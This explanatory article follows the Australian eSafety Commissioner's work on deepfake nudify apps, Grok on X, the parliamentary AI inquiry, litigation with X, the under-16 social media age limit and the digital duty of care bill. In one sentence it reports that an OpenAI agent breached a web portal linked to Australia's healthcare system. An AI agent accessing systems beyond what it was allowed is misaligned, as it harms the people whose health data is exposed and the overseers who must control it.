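Inman Grant told the Press Club that not a week went by without a deepfake crisis in an Australian school. She said that making a convincing pornographic deepfake in 2018 took hundreds of images, a lot of computing power and expertise. By 2025, a pupil could take a few pictures from a classmate's social media and put them into a free nudify service on a phone. She saw "no positive use case" for such apps.

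eSafety approached the problem from both ends. For victims, it relied on the image-based abuse scheme, which treats real and synthetic images alike, and Inman Grant claimed a 98 per cent success rate in getting reported material taken down. It also gave schools plans for managing deepfake incidents and later helped introduce a school-based reporting system. Against the makers, it used the 2024 standards on illegal content. Although those standards do not cover fakes of adults, a provider that blocks Australian users to avoid them protects adults as well.

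By October 2026, eight of the most widely used nudify services had withdrawn from Australia or introduced age restrictions and stricter standards, according to The Queenslander's *Watchdog warns kids at risk from surging AI deepfakes* (2026). This is probably the most concrete result of Inman Grant's AI enforcement. However, the total combines services that left with services that stayed and promised improvements, and an age restriction alone does not stop an adult from using a woman's photograph. According to the same report, incidents involving teenage boys and sexualised fakes of girls were increasing.

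Around the start of 2026, the same abuse was happening on X, a mainstream social network, where users were asking the built-in chatbot Grok to undress people in photographs. Elon Musk's company xAI makes Grok. In January eSafety said that it had received several reports since late 2025 and was investigating. It assessed the reports about adults as image-based abuse. It found that the images in the reports about children did not meet the legal threshold for child sexual exploitation material. It also asked X what safeguards were in place.

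X answered that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. That put the responsibility on the user, an approach Inman Grant had objected to when she worked at Twitter, as X was then called. Later that month, X said it had stopped Grok from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. The Queenslander's account of eSafety's enforcement nine months later includes the eight nudify services but no result against X or xAI.

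### The parliamentary inquiry and the call for inspection

Both houses of Parliament set up a Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence on 20 August 2026 (Webb, Newcomb and colleagues, *From patchwork to playbook*, 2026). The committee soon focused mainly on security. In June an OpenAI agent had breached a web portal linked to Australia's healthcare system, and the breach was not disclosed until September. In early advice to the prime minister on 12 October, the committee recommended placing independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents (Xinhua, *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies*, 2026). It also wanted companies to give security agencies early access to new models as a condition of training them in Australia. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised for the breach and said the company would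 support mandatory reporting of similar incidents.

Inman Grant was due to give evidence in Sydney on 20 October. In its written submission, eSafety concentrated on harm to individuals, as she had in her earlier statements on AI. It warned that an abusive partner could use AI for impersonation or financial abuse, and that victims might turn to a chatbot for support instead of someone trained to help. It also said that generative AI let extremists produce sophisticated propaganda quickly and cheaply.

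eSafety said in the submission that a face swap, a fake dance video or a harmful meme could cause deep distress even if it was not sexual, but that the office "may be unable to seek its removal". This is because Parliament divided the commissioner's powers into separate schemes, and the one for image-based abuse covers only intimate images. If the target is a child, the fake might qualify as cyberbullying. If pupils make a video of their teacher appearing to shout racist abuse, she could lose her job before anyone established that it was fake, but the higher threshold for adults applies, and a court may regard the video as a matter for defamation law.

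In November Inman Grant released a statement marking ten years in the role, evidently counting from the announcement of her appointment. She called for regulators to have the technical skill and power to examine directly how platforms and AI systems work, according to Telecompaper's *eSafety Commissioner calls for greater technical scrutiny of online platforms*. She argued that company policies and assurances are not enough to establish whether safeguards work.

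She had already named three ways to audit an algorithm in a 2023 draft article, released in eSafety's *Log 199 Document Set* (2026): reading its code, querying it through its developer interface, or collecting its public output in bulk. The companion notices show why she might want such powers. Nomi, for example, told eSafety that it was improving its detection of child sexual abuse material. A transparency notice produces only the company's description, but an inspector with access to the system could send it test prompts and count how many got through. Inspectors would have to repeat these tests, because a company can change its model after an inspection.

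Her office may not get the job. According to Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*, the committee's final report, published by 24 November, makes more than 40 recommendations and supports a new AI Safety Regulator, which the prime minister had raised on 10 November. None of the recommendations is law yet. In 2024 eSafety warned that a separate AI regulator could duplicate rules eSafety already enforced. If the government creates the regulator, it would have to decide which of the two inspects chatbots that children use.

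## Disputes over her power to regulate technology companies, 2024 to 2026

Inman Grant's work on AI depends on how far Australian law applies to overseas companies. She tested this in court against X, her former employer, in April 2024, but did not get the ruling she wanted.

### The church stabbing video

On 15 April 2024 an attacker stabbed Bishop Mar Mari Emmanuel as he gave a sermon at a church in Wakeley, Sydney. A video of about 11 seconds spread online, and eSafety asked the large platforms to take it down. Meta, Microsoft, Google, TikTok, Reddit and Telegram complied, according to eSafety. X did not, and on 16 April one of Inman Grant's officers sent it a removal notice listing 65 posts.

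X agreed to geoblock the posts, which means hiding them from anyone whose internet address is in Australia. Inman Grant did not think that was enough, because the many Australians who use virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make them appear to be in another country, could still watch the video. She asked the Federal Court to make X hide the posts worldwide. Justice Kennett granted a temporary order on 22 April but refused to extend it on 13 May.

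Kennett gave his reasons in the Federal Court of Australia's *eSafety Commissioner v X Corp* (2024). Under the Online Safety Act, a company that receives a notice must take "all reasonable steps" to remove the material, and material counts as removed when no user in Australia can reach it. Kennett agreed with Inman Grant that this includes people in Australia who use a VPN, so geoblocking does not fully remove a post. He also saw no substantial chance, on the evidence then available, that X could prove the notice invalid.

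She lost because of how Kennett interpreted the word "reasonable" in the Act. He had no doubt that X could reasonably have chosen to delete the posts, as other platforms had, and American law did not prevent it. But he thought the Act only obliges a company to take steps that it is reasonable to *require*. A worldwide block would let an Australian official decide what people with no connection to Australia could see. That conflicts with the comity of nations, the principle that countries don't interfere in matters under another country's jurisdiction. Both sides' experts on American law also agreed that no US court would enforce such an order.

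Kennett decided only whether to extend a temporary order, and Inman Grant dropped the case in early June, before it reached a final judgment. She said she was weighing litigation across several cases and preferred to defend the notice in the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which could reconsider the decision on its merits. InnovationAus' *eSafety Commissioner ditches legal fight with X* reported that only days earlier, a court had allowed two American digital rights groups to intervene. X called the outcome a win for freedom of speech, according to Canberra Daily.

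Inman Grant said she welcomed a "thorough and independent merits review" by the tribunal, but in October 2024 the two sides agreed on orders that ended the dispute without one. eSafety said it would rather wait for the government's review of the Act than use this case to test how the Act fits with Australia's film classification scheme, which supplies the standard for illegal violence. The Spectator Australia's *The eSafety Commissioner concedes* (2024) treated the settlement as a defeat for her, and it was at least a retreat. Kennett's reasoning suggests that blocking a post in Australia is usually the most she can demand, though it is not a final ruling.

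Elon Musk, who owns X, called her a "censorship commissar" in a post. Michael West Media's *Online safety leader stares down abuse, death threats* (2026) reports that people directed 75,000 posts at her within 24 hours, 80 per cent of them toxic or harmful, including plausible death threats. The article places Musk's post after the announcement of the social media minimum age, though the post appears to date from the stabbing case. Others published her private details and made deepfakes of her. She said in April 2026 that regulators lack the security protection that members of parliament receive, and that "the more they target me, the more I dig in".

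She answered the charge of censorship by saying that most Australians would not accept such footage on broadcast television, so it should not be available to children online at any hour. She also cited X's report to the European Commission that it had deleted 40,000 items worldwide after complaints that they were illegal. The television comparison justifies keeping the video from Australians, which X had largely offered to do, but does not explain why she should decide for people in other countries. The deletions show that X can remove posts worldwide when it wants to, which Kennett had already accepted.

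### Posts about gender

Two later defeats concerned what Australians themselves could read. On 1 July 2025 the Administrative Review Tribunal overturned a removal notice over a post on X by the campaigner Chris Elston (*Decision and Reasons for Decision*, 2025). In the post, Elston misgendered a transgender man and suggested that transgender people belonged in a psychiatric ward. eSafety had treated the post as serious abuse of an adult, but the tribunal decided that it should not have issued a notice.

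The other case threatened eSafety's use of informal requests, which is how it resolves most complaints. eSafety had sent X a "complaint alert" about a post by Celine Baumgarten, who objects to what she sees as gender activism in schools. The tribunal treated the alert as a removal notice, and three judges of the Federal Court of Australia (2026) dismissed Inman Grant's appeal on 18 February 2026. Opposition senator Sarah Henderson called on the minister to find out how many notices had exceeded eSafety's powers. In *Albanese government must investigate misuse of eSafety Commissioner's powers*, she said she was concerned about "widespread misuse", though one case cannot show that misuse was widespread.

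eSafety has since changed its alerts to make clear that a platform need not act on them. A judge whom eSafety quotes in its list of legal proceedings was inclined to think that the commissioner may make requests with no immediate legal consequences. The informal route therefore probably survives, as long as companies can tell a request from an order.

Inman Grant has also had successes against X, which agreed to a penalty of AU$650,000 over a transparency notice. But X has kept contesting her powers, including in *X Corp v eSafety Commissioner* (2026), a Federal Court of Australia case over whether it must obey one of her 2024 industry standards.

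### The social media minimum age

Since 10 December 2025, platforms have had to take reasonable steps to stop Australians under 16 from holding accounts. Parliament set the age, the communications minister decides which platforms the rule covers after taking Inman Grant's advice, and Inman Grant enforces the rule.

Inman Grant objects to calling the rule a ban. In her June 2025 speech to the National Press Club, she called it a "social media delay" that gives children a break from features designed to hold their attention, such as endless scrolling, and gives adults time to teach them to cope. She compared it to beach safety in Australia, where children learn to swim and lifeguards put out flags, but nobody fences off the sea. Children who get around the rule and their parents face no penalty, but a platform could be fined up to AU$49.5 million.

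"Delay" fairly describes the rule's purpose, since every child may join at 16, but for a 13-year-old who already had an account, it works as a ban for up to three years. Inman Grant used the word "ban" herself in February 2026, when she joked that reports of "the death of the social media ban" were exaggerated.

In the same speech she said Australia was treating big technology companies "like the extractive industry it has become". She did not develop the comparison, but she was describing companies that "profit from Australian children" and leave parents to deal with the harm. On that view, children's attention is the resource and companies should pay to make extracting it safe. The comparison leaves out the benefits to children, though she acknowledged elsewhere in the speech that social media gives them connection and belonging.

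She used an eSafety survey of more than 2,600 children aged 10 to 15 as evidence. Of these, 96 per cent had used social media, around seven in ten had encountered content associated with harm, and one in seven reported behaviour resembling grooming. But only 36 per cent of the most recent cases of cyberbullying occurred on social media, while the same share occurred on messaging apps and 26 per cent in games. The age limit does not apply to messaging apps or games. She later said the exemptions were largely because some young people, including those who are LGBTQI+, First Nations or disabled, feel more themselves online, and she did not want to cut them off.

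The main early figure for the rule's success was the 4.7 million accounts that Inman Grant said platforms had restricted. She called this "a stunning success" in her February 2026 *Senate Estimates Opening Statement* and, for comparison, told senators that Australia had 2.5 million children aged 8 to 15.

The first figure counts accounts and the second counts children, so a child with accounts on TikTok, Instagram, Snapchat and YouTube counts four times in the first and once in the second. Comparing the two could therefore give the false impression that the platforms had caught every child almost twice. Some of the accounts may also have been unused spares, and platforms may have mistaken some adults for children. Digital Policy Alert's *eSafety Commissioner commenced evaluation of Social Media Minimum Age* gives a preliminary estimate that the rule would affect about 1.194 million young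 people. If that is right, the platforms restricted about four accounts per affected child, and the number of children affected was just under half of the 2.5 million. Neither figure shows how many accounts the platforms missed or how many children opened new ones.

Inman Grant told the same senators that her office was investigating whether platforms had taken reasonable steps, and in March she said "creative teenagers" were getting around the checks.

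Her critics think the rule has failed. In August 2026, *Government to hand more power to eSafety Commissioner* (2026), an opinion piece in The Spectator Australia, claimed that 80 per cent of children were still using social media. The law restricts accounts, though, and a child can watch many videos without logging in, so the figure may include children without accounts. The claimed figure is also lower than the 96 per cent in eSafety's earlier survey, though the two may not measure the same thing.

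The government evidently also thought enforcement was too weak. It introduced a bill to double the fines for breaking the age limit and let the commissioner demand documents from third parties. The House of Representatives passed the bill. *Senate committee backs bill boosting eSafety commissioner authority* (So, 2026) reported the committee's support in August. The Institute of Public Affairs, a free-market think tank, objected to the wider powers in *Coercive new powers for eSafety to enforce u16 social media ban* and complained that no company had yet been fined. The commissioner has to build a case against a platform before a court will penalise it, so the lack of fines does not prove that companies were obeying.

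An evaluation that eSafety began on 26 February 2026 should provide better evidence. Researchers will follow 4,121 young people aged 10 to 16 and their parents for two years, asking about anxiety, depression, exposure to harm and family conflict, as well as whether the children still have accounts.

### Congress, Westminster and the royal commission

The age limit also drew the US Congress's attention to Inman Grant. Jim Jordan, the Republican chair of the House Judiciary Committee, demanded that she testify in Washington about alleged censorship or risk being found in contempt, according to Biometric Update's *Australia’s eSafety Commissioner stands firm in face of US demands*. She had some reason to take the threat personally because she is a citizen of both Australia and the United States. She called it a "very unprecedented request" to an official of another government and said she was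 only "executing the will and the laws of Australia". Senior legal officials became involved in the response.

That defence is right about the age limit, which Parliament chose, but Inman Grant has more discretion than it implies. She wrote the guidance on what counts as reasonable steps, and her office interpreted the Act as allowing a worldwide removal order.

On 11 March 2026 she gave evidence by video to British MPs who were considering a similar age limit. In the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), she said the aim was to stop "quite predatory" companies from reaching children, not to keep children from technology. The transcript attributes her first two answers to other witnesses. She said she had deliberately set no accuracy rate for age checks because each company knows its users and systems best, but that she would become more prescriptive if this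 approach failed. Her office had grown to nearly 300 people but still faced companies with "deep pockets and expensive lawyers". She wanted other countries to coordinate their rules, partly because different age limits would be hard for companies to follow.

Inman Grant said that one purpose of the evaluation was to build "an evidence base that did not exist" when policymakers made some of their decisions, and that many of them had been avid readers of Jonathan Haidt's book *The Anxious Generation*. Amy Orben, a Cambridge psychologist who advises on the evaluation, told the same hearing that there was strong evidence of both harm and benefit to individual children but mixed evidence for the population as a whole. Orben saw the decision as a choice between the risk of acting on incomplete evidence and the risk of waiting while harm accumulates. Inman Grant's testimony makes it fairly clear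 that Australia chose to act on incomplete evidence.

At home, she argued that she had too little power. She told the Royal Commission on Antisemitism and Social Cohesion that fighting online hate with her current powers was like being "given a fly swatter to kill a swarm of killer bees", according to *‘Fly swatter for killer bees’* in Australian Jewish News. She thought a digital duty of care could take up to two years to legislate. In the meantime, she wanted to make the European Union's voluntary code on online hate mandatory in Australia.

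Her complaint has some basis, because the adult abuse scheme protects particular people, and a post attacking Jews in general may fall outside it, however hateful. Police evidence to the commission was mixed. A Victorian detective said a platform had refused a police request to remove content but complied once eSafety became involved. Western Australia's police had been negotiating an agreement with eSafety since 2022 but had not completed it, and they had no significant direct contact with the agency on online hate and extremism.

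### The digital duty of care

The new duty came sooner than she had expected. It requires online services to identify foreseeable harms to their users and reduce the risk before they happen, which is close to making Safety by Design compulsory. The duty covers games, apps and AI chatbots as well as social media.

The bill also required age checks where children might see pornography, and let users replace an algorithmic feed with posts from accounts they follow. The Senate Environment and Communications Legislation Committee's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026) lists risk assessments, data access for researchers and removal notices for fake nudes among the bill's other provisions. The September exposure draft, the Department of Infrastructure's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026), applies the fake nude power to apps and websites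 designed mainly to make such images, which would let the commissioner act directly against nudify services.

Google, Meta, TikTok and Snap told a Senate inquiry that the bill would lead to widespread censorship, because platforms would remove lawful posts to avoid liability. Free-speech groups said it gave the regulator too much power to decide what was harmful. A senior Google executive warned that the rule on age checks could force the company to block under-18s from Gmail.

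Inman Grant responded to fears that the bill would lead to censorship at the inquiry on 10 November 2026. *Australia's online safety chief rejects censorship fears over new bill* (Stan, 2026) reported that she had seen no indication, particularly in the past two years, "that companies are over-censoring". She argued that companies try to show users as much as they can, regardless of harm. Her reason, according to iTnews' *eSafety rejects warning of internet bill chilling free speech*, was that they make money from engagement. When platforms do remove too much, she said, the usual cause is automated moderation without human checks, not pressure from regulators.

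She is right that platforms have a financial reason not to remove too much, since deleting popular posts loses them views and advertising. But she answered the companies with what they had done under the old law, when they were predicting what they would do under a new one with much larger fines. Her explanation of excessive removals also supports their case, because she had just named automated moderation as the main source of mistakes, and a platform that has to prevent harm across millions of posts will probably use more of it.

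She was willing to change the wording, saying that if lawmakers found the bill too vague, a narrower definition of harmful content would help her office enforce it. This was probably her strongest reply, because a vague law makes companies more likely to remove lawful material and makes the regulator more likely to lose in court, as her office had found with Kennett's reading of "reasonable".

ABC News' *Australia passes online safety law, putting Big Tech at risk* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes a deal in which the Greens supported the government in return for amendments. The Senate passed the bill by 36 votes to 23, and the House of Representatives gave final approval on 25 November by 97 to 43. The Greens' amendments raised the maximum penalty from AU$109 million to 5 per cent of a company's global revenue, which would be AU$15 billion for a company with revenue of AU$300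 billion.

A penalty that large makes the warnings that platforms would remove too much content stronger than they were when Inman Grant answered them. The day before the final vote, the US ambassador, David Brat, was still objecting to "vaguely defined 'harms'" and predicting that platforms would censor lawful speech. Angus Taylor, the opposition leader, called the bill "authoritarian" and promised to repeal it if his party wins the 2028 election.

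### The end of her term

Parliament passed the duty of care less than two months before Inman Grant's term ends in January 2027, so others will handle most of its enforcement. In October McConvey reported that the government could turn eSafety into a committee to handle the work. The September draft gave its removal powers to "the Commissioner", however, and the Associated Press report on the bill's passage mentions no change to the structure of the office. It is unclear whether the new law replaces her post with a committee.

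One argument for dividing the job is that the commissioner enforces rules she has approved or written. The Free Speech Union of Australia's *Fixing the eSafety 'Transparency' Bill* calls the combination "unseemly" and proposes that the competition regulator enforce the age limit and any duty of care instead. Inman Grant says the role's breadth is a strength because complaints alert her office to new harms early. A committee would keep the work in one office, but no single person would decide how far to apply such a broad law.

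It is also unclear who will succeed her and whether she chose to leave. McConvey calls her "outgoing", but her term is ending, so the word would apply whether she declined another term or the government did not offer one.
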